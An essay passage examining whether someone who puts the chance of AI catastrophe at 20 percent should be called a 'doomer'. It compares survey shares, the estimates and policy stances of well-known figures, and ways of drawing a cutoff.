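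People who all put the risk at 20 percent could still disagree about a ban. Someone who also counts the people who would be born over the next thousand years would accept a much longer ban, while someone who thinks rival countries would ignore it might reject even a short one.

This part of the argument also applies to much lower estimates. At 3 percent, the average toll is still 240 million deaths, which would justify a great deal of expense. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AI dooming humanity by 2040 at 2.76 percent. After a live debate with Shapira in 2025, he wrote that we should lower the odds if we can, and that "you don't have to be a doomer to support AI safety". If believing in costly prevention made someone a doomer, he would be one too, so the argument gives no reason to draw the line at 20 percent.

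### Similar estimates, different demands

The weakest part of the case is the claim that people at 20 percent share a practical stance with people at 90, because "drastic prevention" covers very different policies. According to International Business Times, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries that break limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres. Amodei wants outside evaluators and an agreed limit on the pace of progress.

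People inside the AI companies also draw different conclusions from their estimates. Neel Nanda, whose estimate is 10 percent or more, has stayed at Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams works at OpenAI, although he reportedly puts the chance of extinction within three years at 70 percent if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, according to SMARTmania. SMARTmania also reports that Geoffrey Irving, whose estimate is about 50 percent, considers Amodei's plan too weak. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could simply stop.

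AI Impacts' December 2024 survey shows the same loose connection between estimates and policy as the previous round. According to Portfolio, 34 percent of researchers preferred slower progress, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent faster progress. Only 9 percent wanted it "much slower". Fifty-one percent put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. If the people who answered the two questions had similar views, at least one researcher in seven gave an estimate that high without preferring slower progress.

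The weaker stance that society should take the risk seriously and spend more on reducing it can't be what makes someone a doomer, because most of the field shares it. Among the researchers, 72 percent wanted more AI safety research, including many with low estimates.

### Does a person at twenty percent expect to survive?

It would be odd to say that someone who sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is predicting one, just as it would be odd to say that a forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of rain has forecast rain. The word's history also supports not calling this person a doomer, since the oil doomers thought collapse was inevitable.

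Nobody would board a plane with a one-in-five chance of crashing, even though it would probably land. This comparison supports acting on a 20 percent risk, but not calling people who do so "doomers". We would call someone who refused to board sensible, or perhaps frightened, and we wouldn't say they had predicted a crash.

The bigger difficulty is that "expects to avoid it" applies only to the event the person had in mind. One forecaster in the *Roots of Disagreement* study has put his p(doom) at 20 to 30 percent and his estimate for literal extinction at under 5 percent. Someone could also give 20 percent for extinction and still expect humanity to ruin its future in another way. Paul Christiano came close to this in 2023, when he gave 20 percent for the death of most humans and 46 percent for a ruined future.

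Unstated conditions can hide just as much disagreement. A woman might give 20 percent because she thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody slows it down, but expects that somebody will. A man might give the same figure but think a slowdown would make no difference. Her view of the technology is close to Williams's, while the man's view gives no reason to slow down.

Someone at 20 percent expects to avoid doom, provided the figure covers everything they would count as doom and already accounts for what people will do about the danger. If both conditions hold, that expectation is a good reason not to call them a doomer.

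One small poll suggests that far fewer people count as doomers if the word requires expecting a very bad outcome than if a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough. In Cybernews's October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 9.7 percent expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run, according to Playtech. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher. The poll is too small to measure either share precisely, but the first group is less than a quarter the size of the second.

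### How many researchers each cut-off would include

AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gives a better idea of how many researchers would count as doomers at a given cut-off. Of its respondents, 51 percent gave an estimate of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave an estimate of at least 25 percent.

The share at 20 percent or more must lie between those two, or about 390 to 760 of the 1,489 respondents. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because many of the answers between 10 and 25 percent must have been exactly 10.

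At most 26 percent of the researchers put the risk at 50 percent or more. In the 2023 round, about 5 percent put it at 70 percent or more. If researchers were no less worried a year later, then at least roughly 5 percent would have put it at 50 percent or more.

The table compares these shares with those of the 59 safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026, and adds five well-known people.

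| Cut-off | AI researchers | Safety leaders | Well-known people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | Over three quarters | Buterin, Musk, Amodei, Alexander, Shapira |
| 20% | 26–51% | Half to three quarters | Amodei, Alexander, Shapira, perhaps Musk |
| 50% | About 5–26% | A quarter to a half | Shapira, just |

A cut-off of 10 percent would make doomers of half the field. A cut-off of 50 percent would leave out most of the people who lead the effort to prevent a catastrophe. (The safety leaders' question wasn't limited to AI, so their shares for AI alone would be a little lower.)

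A threshold of 20 percent takes in a large share of researchers. This counts against the threshold only if "doomer" is supposed to mean someone with an unusual view, because a definition can cover many people and still be correct. If half of all doctors were vegetarians, for example, "vegetarian" would not need a new definition.

Most people who call someone a doomer seem to mean that the person's estimate is unusually high, because the word works as an insult only if doomers are a fringe. A critic who calls doomers cranks can't comfortably set the threshold at 10 percent, because that would mean calling half of the field cranks.

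The shares may be too high if critics are right that asking about extinction at all makes it seem plausible. They also depend on the wording of the cut-off. IFLScience quotes the 2023 survey team as reporting the share of respondents who gave a "greater than 10 percent chance" on some questions and the share who gave "at least 10 percent" on another. Only the second wording includes people who answered exactly 10 percent. Because that is one of the most popular answers in the survey, including or excluding them could change the share a lot.

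### Is twenty percent low?

An estimate of 20 percent is high among AI researchers, though low compared with Yudkowsky's 95 percent or more. It is twice the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, where between 49 and 74 percent of respondents gave a lower figure, and about fifty times the superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction. It is slightly below the safety leaders' median of 25 percent and far below the average of 50.5 percent among the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

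Language models mostly give estimates below 20 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that more expensive models gave higher figures, but a typical model at the top of the price range still gave only 13.2 percent. The models probably repeat what people have written, so their estimates are weak evidence about whether 20 percent is too high.

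Whether a probability counts as low also depends on how bad the outcome would be. A 20 percent chance of rain is low enough to leave the umbrella at home, but a surgeon who thought an optional operation had a 20 percent chance of killing the patient would probably refuse to operate.

A 20 percent cut-off that ignored dates could label the less worried of two people a doomer. It would include someone who gives a 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100, which is about 3 percent for the next ten years if the risk is spread evenly. It could leave out Hubinger, whose "more than 10 percent" covers only those ten years.

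### Six hard cases

The next table applies the four common meanings of "doomer" to six people, in order of their estimates.

| Person | Estimate | Thinks costly prevention is justified | Thinks catastrophe more likely than not | Practically certain, or has given up | Wants AI slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum writer | 2.76% (2025) | Probably | No | No | Not stated |
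| Vitalik Buterin | 12% (2025) | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% (undated) | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Dario Amodei | 25% (2025) | Yes | Not on this figure | No | Slowed, not stopped |
| Scott Alexander | About 33% (2023) | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Liron Shapira | About 50% (2025) | Yes | On the line | No | Yes |

All six people meet or probably meet the mildest definition, and none meets the one that requires certainty. The mildest definition doesn't distinguish Shapira from a man who thinks humanity has a 97 percent chance of being fine.

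Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". People often list this as his p(doom), but he wasn't necessarily talking about extinction. The phrase could also cover a lasting dictatorship. If extinction made up the same share of his 25 percent as mass death did of Christiano's 46 percent, his figure for extinction would be about 11 percent. Only Amodei knows the real proportion, so we can't tell whether he would pass a 20 percent cut-off for extinction.

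He is also the hardest case for the view that "doomer" names a practical stance, because he builds advanced AI while asking the whole industry to slow down. His defenders can say that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would carry on. Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned that the people there understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Both accounts are consistent with an estimate of 25 percent, but they would also be consistent with 5 or 60 percent.

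Musk is hard to place because his estimate varies. The New York Times guide gave 10 to 20 percent, and other lists give 10 to 30. A cut-off of 20 percent falls in the middle of the wider range, so whether he meets it depends on which interview a journalist uses. He has also demanded a pause, founded an AI company and backed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

Buterin gave his estimate of 12 percent in August 2025. He promotes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means developing technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, faster than those that help attackers. Although d/acc is a response to danger, its main proposal is to build certain things faster. His estimate is inside Musk's range and above Nanda's minimum, yet the three men have responded to the risk very differently.

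Alexander, the blogger who argued in October 2026 that AI safety is not a corporate plot, put his p(doom) at about a third in a 2023 essay, "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)". He may have changed his mind since. The title is more useful here than the number, because he concedes in the brackets that he is a doomer to some extent, which makes sense only if being one is a matter of degree.

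Shapira puts the chance that advanced AI kills everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50 percent and calls himself a doomer. A definition that requires catastrophe to be more likely than not would, if read strictly, exclude him at exactly 50 percent, which would be strange because he is one of the few people who use the label for themselves. He also thinks that arguing over 30 versus 70 percent is mostly a waste of time, so he would probably group someone at 20 percent with himself rather than with a sceptic at 0.1 percent.

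The Effective Altruism Forum writer arrived at 30.63 percent when he went through the arguments on his own. His all-things-considered estimate, which makes him seem the easiest to exclude, is 2.76 percent. To get it, he multiplied the first figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem to be panicking.

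The last step is mistaken because factors of this kind should multiply the odds, not the probability. Correcting this gives about 3.8 percent, a small change. The choice of factors matters much more. A commenter pointed out that the superforecasters came from a study that had deliberately sought out sceptics, which makes their low figure weaker evidence. Without the superforecaster factor, he would be at about 17 percent. The factor for calm developers also looks doubtful now that Amodei and Sam Altman have publicly asked for a slower pace. Without either factor, he would be at 25 percent, the same as Amodei.

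Those aren't his estimates, and he might have good reasons to keep both factors. But with a cut-off of 20 percent, he would count as a doomer on his own reading of the arguments and as a non-doomer once he defers to other people. Hinton has a similar problem with a cut-off of 50 percent. He has said that his own impression is above it, but the figure he usually gives in public is well below it.

A person's place in the table is a poor guide to what they do. Musk and Amodei both build advanced AI, and both have higher estimates than Buterin, who doesn't run an AI company. Shapira, whose estimate is 50 percent, wants a pause, while Williams worked at OpenAI with a conditional estimate of 70 percent. People's response to the risk seems to depend at least as much on whether they think their own work makes things safer, and whether they believe others would stop if they did, as on their estimate.

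### Could anyone defend a sharp cut-off?

If someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent is a doomer, it is hard to see why someone at 19 percent isn't, and the same reasoning applies at 18 and all the way down. Philosophers have discussed this problem since antiquity, usually with heaps of sand or bald men as examples. It doesn't make the word meaningless, since some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose first.

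People draw sharp lines through gradual differences when they have a practical reason. A country may set its voting age at 18, even though people mature gradually, because election officials need one rule for everyone. A survey analyst counting worried researchers also needs a cutoff, and 10 or 25 percent will do if the analyst says which. But nobody has to decide officially who is a doomer, so people have no such reason to draw a sharp line in ordinary speech.

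The most defensible cutoff is 50 percent, because above it a person thinks catastrophe is more likely than survival. But few people's estimates are that precise. Christiano's answer drifts between 33 and 66 percent from day to day, so he would count as a doomer on some days and not on others.

Defining doomers as people whose estimates are above the field's median would at least identify those who are more worried than their colleagues, but the median can change between surveys. A researcher at 7 percent was above the median in 2023 and below it in the next survey, so she could have lost the label without changing her mind.

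Another option is to call people doomers if their estimate is high enough for them to want AI slowed down. An estimate above the threshold would then always match support for a slowdown, but the threshold would vary from person to person because people differ in how much risk they will accept.

Rob Bensinger divides p(doom) estimates into several bands instead of drawing one line, but people in the same band can still differ a lot. The Effective Altruism Forum writer at 2.76 percent and Buterin at 12 percent would both be "AGI-wary". Amodei, who sells advanced AI, and Shapira, who wants people to stop building it, would both be "AGI-alarmed".

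Alexander's title suggests that people can use "doomer" as a matter of degree, without a cutoff. They can say that Shapira is more of a doomer than Alexander, and Alexander more of one than Buterin, just as one man can be balder than another. But these comparisons work only if the estimates are about the same thing. Shapira's figure is for everyone dying within our lifetimes, while Buterin's 12 percent includes up to 3 percentage points for something other than extinction by 2050.
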